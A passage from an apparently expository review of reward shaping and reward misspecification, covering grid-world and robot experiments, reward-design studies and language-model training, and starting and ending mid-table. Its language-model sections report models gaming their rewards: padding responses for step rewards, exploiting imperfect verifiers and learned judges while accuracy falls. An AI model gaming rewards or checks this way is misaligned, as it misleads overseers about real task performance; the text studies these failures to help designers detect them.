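| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
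| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping raised the success rate on DoorKey-8×8 from near zero to near 100%. On FourRooms, where the agent only has to navigate to a goal, every shaped reward, including the human-written one, did worse than no shaping. The language model's first attempt beat no shaping on six of the nine tasks, though on two of them by less than one percentage point.

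The experiment can show whether the shaping reward caused a difference in performance, because the agents without shaping and those with the model's first attempt had the same task, learning algorithm and number of training episodes. The reward was the only planned difference between them. The result of six out of nine doesn't estimate how often shaping helps in practice, since the researchers chose the tasks and a different selection could have given a different count.

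Chance in training could still account for some of the gaps. On DoorKey-8×8, the success rates under the model's first attempts had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, which means that many agents either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. To separate the effect of chance from that of the reward function, the researchers trained 25 agents, one for each combination of five generated functions and five seeds. They attributed 96% of the variance in success rate to the choice of reward function, with an interval of 66% to 100%, and none of it to the seed. On KeyCorridor, the reward function's estimated share was 50%, but this was much less certain, with an interval of 0% to 90%.

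Another of their experiments tests the effect of a bonus's size. Random network distillation gives an agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. It trains one neural network to predict the output of another and uses the prediction error to measure novelty. On DoorKey-5×5, which agents solve without help, the success rate averaged over ten seeds stayed at 100% when the bonus had a weight of 0.01, but fell to 14.8% at a weight of 0.1 and 4.5% at 0.5. The formula for the bonus was the same every time, so a designer could not have predicted which agents would fail by reading the code for the novelty measure.

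The failures also depend on which model writes the reward and what information it has. The researchers repeated the DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor experiments with a prompt that fully described the actions and observations and warned of common mistakes. First attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5 then averaged 79.2% and 52.1%, while those by Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, averaged 91.1% and 84.2%. Results from the basic prompt are therefore weak evidence of how often current models write misleading rewards when given good instructions.

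### More capable agents

After further training, the agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were better at earning reward, but their success rate had fallen. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had studied this relationship more broadly in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built simulations covering traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and an Atari game, each with a flawed proxy reward for training and a true reward for measuring the outcome. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural network, the length of training, the precision of the actions or the noise in the observations.

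More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In one traffic simulation, the true objective was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to let cars merge onto the highway. Above a certain size, the networks learned to hold cars on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast but left the waiting cars stopped. The true reward fell sharply at that size, with no sign of the drop in the results from smaller networks.

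These proxies were mostly flawed objectives, not shaping terms added to a correct reward. The same mechanism applies to shaping, because an agent trained on shaped return also gets better at whatever raises that return. A shaping term that passed its tests with a small network or a short training run may therefore need retesting with a larger network or a longer run.

Later work has looked for ways to optimise a flawed reward without this loss. Laidlaw and colleagues compared two penalties for moving away from a base policy in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations. Penalising changes in which states the agent visits and which actions it takes there protected true reward better than the more common penalty on changes in its action probabilities. Such a penalty limits how far the agent can exploit the proxy, but it requires a reasonable base policy.

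### The same reward with different learning settings

An agent's learning settings can also change whether a reward works. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) with a task called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a small grid with food in one place and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the task metric is the number of steps on which it is not hungry.

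The reward function in this task assigns a number to each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. A designer who wants a well-fed agent might reasonably add a reward for not being thirsty, since the agent has to drink before it can eat. But if that reward is too large, the agent can earn more by staying beside the water than by looking for food.

Booth and colleagues evaluted 5,196 of these reward functions under different discount factors and learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates. They then compared the reward functions' rankings across settings, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, so how well a reward function worked under one setting was almost no help in predicting its rank under another.

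Random variation between training runs can also lower a rank correlation, especially when many rewards perform about equally well. Booth and colleagues re-ran extreme cases for 1,000 trials, which greatly reduces the effect of chance there. They worry that designers overfit a reward to the learning algorithm they test it with, and they also looked for this habit in a study of experts.

These experiments are several years old and the task is tiny, but Müller and Kudenko's more recent grid agents were also sensitive to their settings, even with potential-based rewards. A designer who changes the learning settings therefore has to measure task performance again, even if the reward stays the same.

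### Gains in success and gains in speed

Much of the evidence for shaping comes from tasks in which an agent without it almost never succeeds. The gain on DoorKey-8×8 is hard to attribute to anything other than shaping. Test runs for revised rewards used up to 1,500 extra episodes, so the researchers also gave agents without shaping a total of 4,500 episodes. The success rate of these agents rose only from 2.3% to 4.7%, compared with 97.6% for agents with the revised rewards.

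Extra training made much more difference on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. With the standard reward, which agents already receive at every step, the average return was 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600. None of the language-model rewards produced an average return above 525. A team with a limited budget would have done better to keep the standard reward and train for longer.

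When agents can already learn from the success signal, shaping may mainly speed up learning. On ten simulated tasks, Tan and colleagues' full method reached a final success rate of 81.0%, compared with 79.9% for a success-only reward. The shaped agents needed 395 episodes to reach 80% of their final success rate, while the success-only agents needed 560. On eight real-robot tasks the gain in success was much larger, from 68.0% to 95.2%, but it is harder to attribute to the reward alone because the baseline was another research group's method.

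In *AtomicRL*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how often an agent should receive a reward. They used LIBERO-LONG, a set of ten simulated robot-arm tasks that each require several steps in the right order. Some agents received a reward only for finishing the whole task. Others also received one for each subtask, or a shaping reward for progress throughout the episode. They tested all three reward schemes with PPO and with their own variant, SAPO, which reduces the penalty on earlier, correct actions when the arm fails at a later subtask.

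| Reward | Success with PPO | Success with SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task only | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Whole task and subtasks | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| Whole task and continuous progress | 81.8% | 89.0% |

With PPO, success was higher when rewards were more frequent. With SAPO, however, the subtask reward led to a success rate 0.4 percentage points higher than continuous progress did. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that denser rewards do not always perform better, and suggest that extra rewards may distract a competent agent from finishing the task. But at the 50 trials per task they describe, the difference is only two episodes out of 500.

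The paper does not report how many training runs were used for each result or give training returns for these comparisons, so the table cannot show that the progress reward was misleading. At most, it supports the conclusion that the reward mattered less here than the learning algorithm. Switching from PPO to SAPO raised success by 7 to 10 points, while the largest difference between rewards under either algorithm was 3.6 points.

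The progress reward in *AtomicRL* is also an imperfect test of potential-based shaping. It gives the discounted change in a progress score but omits the shaping term on the last step of an episode, including when the episode ends at a time limit. Grześ showed that this omission does not preserve the optimal policy. An arm that runs out of time near the end of its task keeps the shaping reward for the progress it made. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues limit the effect by shrinking the shaping reward as training proceeds. With this change, SAPO succeeded in 89.6% of episodes, three more in every 500 than with a constant weight.

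### Success that leaves something out

All of these comparisons assume that success rate captures what the designers want. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which completing the task is only half of the objective. An agent enters a simulated place such as a café, where it may have to order at the counter and then leave. The other characters follow an arbitrary local rule that the agent does not know, such as which door to use or how to queue. The simulation allows the agent to break the rule, but doing so brings a visible sanction and a reward penalty.

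Li and colleagues measure *task success* and *joint success* separately. Task success is the share of the two goals that the agent completes, while joint success requires completing both goals with no rule violations. They designed each test episode so that the shortest route breaks the rule. A planner that ignores the rule scores 100% on task success and 0% on joint success.

Li and colleagues also trained reinforcement learning agents from scratch for one million steps, one for each of 50 rules. The agents used DQN, an algorithm in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. In places where the agents had trained, the simpler of two network designs reached 10.7% task success and 8.0% joint success. When Li and colleagues removed the penalties for violations and collisions, task success rose to 100%. The agents could evidently learn the errands, but the penalties made this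 much harder.

The planner that breaks the rule in every episode has the same task success as one that plans with the rule and never breaks it, so a perfect score on the errands does not show that an agent has followed the rule. Li and colleagues can tell the two apart because they wrote the rules and the simulator checks every move against them.

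## Experiments in training language models

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, a program can check the final answer but usually not the reasoning behind it. The model writes one *token* at a time, each a word or part of a word. Each token is an action, the text so far is the state, and a whole response is an episode. In the simplest set-up, the program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Researchers call training with such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is sparse because the model receives only one number for a response of several hundred tokens.

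### Rewards added to an answer check

Designers therefore add rewards for other things a program or second model can measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that a model may solve a problem but write the answer in a form the checker can't match, which is a practical reason to reward format. A length term can discourage rambling. Designers may reward agents that use tools for valid calls or for reaching milestones toward a goal. A *process reward* scores each step of a response, often with another language model as the judge.

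Some of these terms are only loosely related to correctness. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three of the five best reward functions from an automated search counted features of the model's "thinking" section without checking the answer. One gave 3.0 for at least three separate lines, three times what a correct answer earns in the simplest set-up. The paper warns that this formula is an obvious target for padding, but it does not report that padding occurred in training.

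### How summed step rewards favour padding

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a judge adds 0.2 for every sound step. A model writes three responses to the same problem. The first solves it in four steps. The second uses the same four steps and then restates them in six more. The third is long and mostly sound but contains an error and gets the wrong answer.

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, as in *SpeechGym*.

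| Response | Correctness | Step rewards | Total | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4 sound steps | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.53 |
| Correct, same 4 steps and 6 restatements | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | +0.67 |
| Wrong, 11 sound steps and 1 error | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | −0.13 |

The concise correct response has the lowest total reward, so training discourages it more than the wrong one. With the correctness reward alone, both correct responses would be 0.33 above the average reward and the wrong one 0.67 below it. If the model learns to add restatements to every response, its reward rises without any improvement in accuracy.

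*Stop Summation* (2025) found that summing step rewards during training made "thinking" steps more likely, and the model learned to reflect on problems without solving them. The paper instead uses the lowest step score, which an extra step can't raise. An extra step could still raise an average if restatements scored higher than difficult steps. Rewarding only the change in progress would also work in this example, because a restatement makes no progress.

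Other formulas can have the opposite effect on length. In another of the paper's cases, the calculation penalised responses with more steps, so the model learned to put everything into one enormous step. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) derived a reward for each token from the logarithm of the probability that a trained model gave it. These logarithms are never positive, so an extra token can never raise the total, which favours short responses. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the value that an earlier version of the same model gave each token.

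A correctness reward can also lengthen responses, but with better reason if correct responses are longer than incorrect ones. *Cliff* (2026) presents a method that learns process rewards from the first mistake in a response, and its analysis shows that GRPO encourages longer responses only in that case. Cliff's own reward makes lengthening easier by an amount that depends on one weight, and setting that weight to zero prevents the model from gaining reward by lengthening alone.

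### Process reward rises and results fall

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained with an outcome reward plus a process reward at a fixed weight. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward declined. Late in training, the agent continued to call tools and gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. It scored lower on all but one type of task than an agent trained only on the outcome reward.

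The researchers suggest that the rewarded behaviour helped at first but later used up the agent's limited number of interactions. Reducing the process weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the decline, so the process reward was apparently useful only early in training.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained to write critiques. At first its designers rewarded recall, the share of the points in a human critique that the model also made. The model wrote too many critiques, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark scores. The designers later switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant points. After longer training, the process reward rose again while the outcome reward fell, because the model was repeating identical critiques. They then told the judge to check for repetition first.

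Researchers need to investigate a fall in accuracy before attributing it to worse reasoning. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 320 held-out questions dropped from 50.0% to 7.2% after GRPO training. The share of responses with an answer in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole drop. Its responses had also grown to almost exactly the limit of 256 tokens. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned not to commit to an answer or had run out of tokens before giving one.

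Some process-reward failures can be detected from the reward alone. *Stop Summation* describes a run in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained with doubled process rewards. Training collapsed at step 365, and reward and accuracy fell sharply together.

### A search agent with five rewards

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, gives a fuller account of one such failure and the attempts to fix it. The agent is a model with 4 billion parameters that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Its first multi-part reward was a plain sum:

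reward = F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions

F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how well the retrieved text supports the answer. The other terms penalise the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed tool calls. The w's are fixed weights.

The task metric was *exact match*, the share of held-out questions for which the agent's answer matched the correct one. It averaged about 26.8% at step 500 but had fallen to about 19.9% by step 1,000, although the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding measure had reached about 88%. At step 1,302, the agent's responses grew long enough to hit the length limit, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit to test whether it was the cause, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

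The size of the earlier 6.9-point drop is uncertain. Early evaluations in the project used only about 36 questions per dataset, so the margin of error on a single dataset is about 16 percentage points either way. An average over several datasets has a smaller margin, but chance could still account for part of the drop.

The obvious response would be to remove the four extra terms. When Verma did this and trained on F1 alone, the agent made large numbers of needless searches and the run collapsed, so Verma stopped it at about step 600. The plain sum survived longer but performed worse than a version that *gated* the extra terms, meaning that it multiplied them by a number that depends on how correct the answer is:

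reward = F1 + g × (sum of the other four terms), where g = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1))

The gate g is 0 for an entirely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. The table shows its effect on four invented responses.

| Response | F1 | Other terms | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but looks well supported | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Half right, no other credit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
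| Right and well supported | 1 | +0.6 | 1.6 | 1.44 |
| Wrong after many needless searches | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, the agent earns more for a wrong answer that looks well supported than for a half-right one. The gate reverses that order. When the answer is wrong, the gate also removes the last row's penalty for searching too much. If every attempt at a question is entirely wrong, all of them earn 0, as with a sparse reward. Verma recommends gating only when the agent gets a nonzero F1 score on a reasonable fraction of its attempts.

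To explain the collapse under F1 alone, Verma argues that several different rewards are less likely to all stop providing useful differences at once. This is plausible, but the ablations don't test it directly. They appear to be single runs, and the experiments that remove one term at a time are incomplete: the run without grounding ran out of memory, the one without the cost term was paused, and the one without the redundancy term had not started. The best gated agent scored 30.8% in one later evaluation and 23.1% in another, each with 500 questions per dataset, so Verma relies on the agents' ranking rather than their absolute scores.

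Task performance can also rise when the training reward barely moves. Verma rewrote the search tool description that the agent reads, then continued training. The training reward hardly changed, but results on held-out questions improved strongly. Raising the turn limit to four added about 15 points on questions that require several searches. Neither change altered the reward function, but a designer who had changed it at the same time could easily have attributed the gains to the new reward.

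### Partial credit on failed attempts

The case for adding rewards is strongest in tasks where most attempts fail. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used a method they call ADMIRE to train agents to operate Android phones. When an agent completes a task, a language model extracts a list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked", from the successful attempt. Later attempts earn credit for reaching the milestones in order, and the language model updates the list if an agent finds a better route.

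In ADMIRE, if an attempt succeeds, only the steps that reach a milestone receive extra reward. If it fails, every step receives a reward equal to the fraction of milestones that the attempt reached, and the steps that reached them also receive a bonus. An agent that opened the right app and found the right menu before failing therefore learns from the attempt.

Zheng and colleagues removed or added parts of this reward to see which mattered. Removing the fractional credit from failed attempts caused the largest drop in performance. Giving the same credit to every step of successful attempts also lowered performance. They argue that this is because success is already a sufficient signal, and rewarding every step makes the important ones harder to pick out.

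They also varied the weight on all the milestone rewards. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, the larger of their two models succeeded on 39.7% with a weight of 0 and 44.0% with a weight of 0.3. Performance stayed high up to a weight of about 0.75 and declined at 0.9. The formula suggests that it declined because, at 0.9, a failed attempt that reached nearly every milestone could earn more per step than a successful one. The most that any step of a failed attempt can earn from milestones is 0.45 at a weight of 0.3 and 1.35 at 0.9, while the reward for success is 1.

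The gain from 39.7% to 44.0% amounts to five more tasks out of 116, though Zheng and colleagues mark the result as statistically significant. The gain also depended on how they awarded partial credit. When GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, scored each step instead, the larger model reached 36.2%, less than with no partial credit. The smaller model reached 26.7% with no partial credit, 27.5% with GPT-4o's scores and 31.0% with milestones.

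Some of the experiments above fade out the extra reward during training, and ADMIRE does so by default. But keeping the reward's weight constant did not hurt the phone agent, and it slightly improved results on a second set of tasks. Unlike the video-editing agent, the phone agent didn't need the fading, perhaps because ADMIRE's milestones keep changing to match the best known route.

### Gains from rewards with no information

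Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that a model's task performance can rise after a designer adds a reward, even if the model did not learn what the reward described. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. It solved 49.4% of them before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
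|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Most common answer among 64 earlier responses | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the response | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding the model by coin toss, regardless of its response, improved its mathematics score by more than the 13.8 points gained with the format reward in the last row. A designer who had tested only the format reward might have concluded that teaching the model to box its answers caused the improvement.

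Llama and OLMo models, from two other developers, mostly improved little or got worse with the same uninformative rewards. Qwen2.5-Math often wrote its reasoning as computer code, even though it could not run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it used code and 28.0% of the time when it did not. Training, even with spurious rewards, raised the share of responses that used code from 65% to over 90%.

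A random reward should favour no behaviour on average, so something else in the training must have favoured the habit. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute it to *clipping*, which in GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before clipping stops the update. A token at 0.9 would have a limit of 1.08, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping therefore restrains increases in rare tokens more than in common ones, so random updates can strengthen what the model already tends to do.

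Later researchers reproduced the gains but disagreed about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites that paper's finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues had themselves found much weaker effects on AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed scores there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

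Contamination does not explain all the gains. *Checking the Checkers* also describes work that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the clipping effect was too small to matter, and concludes that the question is still open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model on sequences of random tokens in place of mathematics problems and rewarded it at random. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens without the instruction gave sharply different results, so the prompt evidently drew out a skill the model already had.

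Part of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the standard chat format substantially lowered the Qwen base models' accuracy, so training might simply reverse that drop. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a note by the researchers who ran the original experiments, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with the default prompt.

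To find out whether a reward's content matters, researchers need to compare it with an uninformative reward in the same training set-up. In the table, the correct-answer reward beat the coin-toss reward by 7.7 points, which is a better estimate of how much the right answers contributed than the full 29.1-point gain. When a second reward is added to the correctness reward, the equivalent test is to leave the correctness reward unchanged and shuffle the added one. ADMIRE's comparison with an outcome-only agent shows that the milestone reward as a whole helped, but awarding the same credits at random steps would show how much the choice of milestones contributed. Its agents were also all Qwen models, so the result needs repeating on another model family.

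### When there is no original reward

The shaping experiments above all add terms to a task reward, but much language-model training has no task reward. Its only reward may be the score from a *reward model*, a neural network that learns, often from people's preferences, to predict how good a response is. Bahrpeyma distinguishes replacing the reward in this way from adding terms to it. Training on this score can exploit the reward model's errors, a problem researchers call *over-optimisation*.

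*Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes training language models against two learned judges of mathematical reasoning. With one judge, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the other, reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy dropped to zero. When the researchers rephrased responses from a trained model without changing the mathematics, the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, so the judge had evidently been rewarding style as well as reasoning.

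A program that checks answers can have similar faults. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an imperfect checker accepted 69.5% of a model's test answers before GRPO training and 99.4% afterwards, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Reward and correctness moved in opposite directions in all five training runs, making this the best-replicated example of such a split among the language-model experiments here.

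These curves look just like those from misleading shaping, but the remedies differ. The designers of the video-editing agent could reduce the process weight to zero and continue training on the outcome, but if a reward model is the only source of reward, reducing its weight to zero leaves nothing to train on. In both experiments, the researchers could see the failure because they knew the correct answers. For a task such as writing a helpful reply, they would have to collect new human judgements to learn whether higher scores meant better replies.

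## Case reports and studies of how rewards are designed

Researchers ran most of the experiments above to study rewards, but designers who just want a working agent also write misleading ones. The best-known evidence for this is a handful of stories that people have retold for years. Two studies examined ordinary practice more systematically, one by auditing research papers on self-driving cars and the other by watching 30 people design a reward.

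### A bicycle, a soccer player and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal a kilometre away. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a popular article in Danish, explains that the agent learned to balance without hints, purely from a penalty for falling over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they learned to stay up.

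The second stage produced the circling that Bahrpeyma recounts, in which the agent collected a reward for progress without reaching the goal. Suppose the reward is 1 point for every metre closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. On each lap the bicycle gets closer by the diameter of the circle and then moves away again, so it earns one point per metre of diameter. The lap is π times as long as the diameter, so circling earns about 0.32 points per metre ridden, whatever the size of the circle. Riding straight earns 1 point per metre but ends at the goal after 1,000 metres. Without discounting or any reward for arriving, the total from circling passes the total from riding straight after about 3,140 metres and keeps growing.

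Randløv and Alstrøm's abstract reports that the agent learned to balance and then ride to the goal, so they got past the circling. People who retell the story usually end with the circling, and they rarely say how many agents circled or what return they earned. Shaping may not have been essential. About twenty years later, Le and colleagues used newer algorithms to train a single agent that balanced a simulated bicycle and steered it to its target without shaping.

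The soccer example has a weaker source, a personal communication from David Andre and Astro Teller that Ng, Harada and Russell reported in 1999. Andre and Teller were training a soccer player and rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible. The brief account omits the size of the reward, the number of training runs and any measure of how well the agent played. Potential-based shaping would have removed the incentive, because each loss of contact would have cancelled the reward for the touch.

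OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players' scores. OpenAI had put the game in an internal benchmark on the assumption that the score reflected finishing the race, so anyone who read only the benchmark score would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do.

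OpenAI's post does not name the learning algorithm, the number of training runs or the share of races the agent finished. It makes clear that the points came from the game and mentions no added reward term. DeepMind (2020), in contrast, says that the agent received a *shaping* reward for hitting the targets and that this reward changed the optimal policy.

This difference affects the remedy. If the designers had added target points to a reward for finishing, they could have replaced the points with a potential-based term and kept the reward for finishing. The game as OpenAI describes it had no reward for finishing. Rewarding targets through a potential alone would have given every policy the same return, so the agent would have had no incentive to race. OpenAI suggested supplying the missing objective from other sources, such as human demonstrations, human feedback or experience of similar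 games.

### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

Stories like these show that designers write misleading rewards, but people repeat them because they are striking, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, started from a research field instead of known failures, reviewing 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Thirteen were all they had found in leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the survey began, and the other six came from respected venues that focus more on driving. They arbitrarily chose ten as "focus papers" and tried to establish every detail of each one's reward, usually by writing to its authors.

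Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping and thought another two arguably did. The judgement is partly subjective because there is no agreed reward for good driving to compare against when deciding which terms are shaping. Some rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, pass other vehicles or steer straight. These habits are sensible in most traffic, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

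Eight of the 13 were among the focus papers, so Knox and colleagues could examine them more closely.

| What the paper did | Shaped focus papers (of 8) |
|---|---|
| Separated the shaping terms from the original reward | 0 |
| Discussed policy invariance or another guarantee | 0 |
| Acknowledged that it used shaping | 2 |
| Discussed a harmful effect of its shaping | 1 |
| Reported return | 3 |

None of the eight papers separated shaping rewards from the rest of the reward, so the three that reported return presumably reported shaped return. Most of the eight compared agents on other measures of performance instead. Those measures can show that a car crashes often, but without the return a reader can't tell whether the reward favoured crashing or the agent failed to maximise it.

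Readers would also have struggled to work out for themselves whether the shaping was safe, because only one of the ten focus papers fully described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step length. Grześ showed that whether shaping is safe can depend on how an episode ends as well as on the formula for the shaping term.

The rewards had faults beyond shaping. As one of their proposed sanity checks, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher return. This can happen even when the penalty for a crash looks large. If a full trip earns 100 points for progress and a crash costs 30, a car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 30 = 20 points, while a parked car gets 0.

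Knox and colleagues also considered a progress reward of their own, which rewards the car for the fraction of the route it completes, so that a full trip always adds up to 1. A car that stops halfway on every trip then has the same average return as one that completes half of its trips and never sets out on the rest, although the researchers would much prefer the second car for their own commutes.

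They found no car in these papers circling endlessly like the bicycle or the boat. They suggest that trial and error explains this, since a designer who saw such behaviour would adjust the reward until it stopped. Less obvious faults can go unnoticed. In the one paper that discussed a harmful effect, a simulated racing car failed to take the best line partly because its reward encouraged it to stay in the centre of the track. Designers' first attempts therefore probably go badly wrong more often than published papers show.

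The audit measures how researchers wrote and reported rewards, not how much harm the shaping did. Knox and colleagues did not train new agents with and without shaping, so some of the 13 shaped rewards may have helped. The figure of 13 in 19 also comes from a single application, where a trip can last many minutes before its outcome is known, so designers probably have more reason to add shaping than in tasks with quick results.

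### Thirty people and four numbers

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched what it did, adjusted the reward and trained again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then observed 30 people at work in one-hour sessions.

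The participants came from four US research universities. Booth and colleagues call them experts, though passing a class that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Seventeen were doctoral students and seven were undergraduates. Each chose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and could win a small bonus if their agent was among the ten best.

The task was Hungry Thirsty, the grid world in which Booth and colleagues also compared 5,196 reward functions. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, and a designer can reproduce the task metric exactly by giving a reward of 1 when the agent is fed and 0 when it is hungry.

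An agent may perform badly because its reward is faulty or because it needs more training. Booth and colleagues distinguished these cases with *value iteration*, which calculates a nearly optimal policy directly from the rules of the environment. They calculated one policy from the participant's reward and discount factor and another from the plain reward for being fed, then ran each for 100 episodes. If both policies kept the agent fed for the same number of steps, the participant's reward was valid for that layout of the grid.

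Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. In the second case, 53% of the participants had therefore written a reward whose best policy does the task less well than another policy would. Further training could not have solved this problem, because these rewards favour the wrong policy.

Some participants may never have seen the layouts that exposed the fault. The software drew new positions for food and water each time a participant trained an agent, and only four of the twelve possible layouts put them in opposite corners. If all layouts were equally likely, someone who trained three agents, the required minimum, had about a 30% chance of seeing none of those four. The test is also strict. A reward fails even if its best policy feeds the agent only slightly less often, so the 53% includes both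 mild and severe faults.

The participants had little need to take this risk, because every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward, but 97% of participants shaped it anyway. Booth and colleagues later used four algorithms to compare 107 reward functions that participants had tried in their sessions and that were valid in easy layouts. The plain reward did best with PPO and A2C, but another reward did better with each of the other two algorithms, so shaping sometimes helped.

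### Choosing a reward that suits one algorithm

Participants tried about four different reward functions on average, and many discarded one that was better than the one they submitted. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on each participant's rewards using standard versions of three algorithms. They counted a participant as having *overfitted* if a discarded reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one of the algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted.

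One of the 15, P20, abandoned one reward and submitted another. When Booth and colleagues trained agents on both with DDQN, a variant of DQN, the abandoned reward kept the agent fed for about 28 of the 200 steps in an episode, and the submitted one for about 0.2. The submitted reward used much larger values, up to 100 instead of 1, which may have suited the settings P20 was using.

Booth and colleagues' introduction attributes the figure of 15 in 22, or 68%, to experts in general, but the 15 make up half of all 30 participants. The criterion was also lenient. A discarded reward had to win by only 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes, or four steps per episode, and each participant's rewards had three chances to do so. Booth and colleagues averaged each result over only ten training runs, so random differences between runs could have accounted for some of the smaller wins, but not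 for a gap as large as P20's.

### A reward for drinking water

Participant P25 set the four reward values by ranking the agent's situations, from 1 for being fed and not thirsty to −1 for being hungry and thirsty. P25 placed the other two situations in between and thought relieving thirst was more important than relieving hunger.

| Situation | P25's reward per step | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
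| Fed, not thirsty | 1.0 | About ten steps beside the food, until thirst returns |
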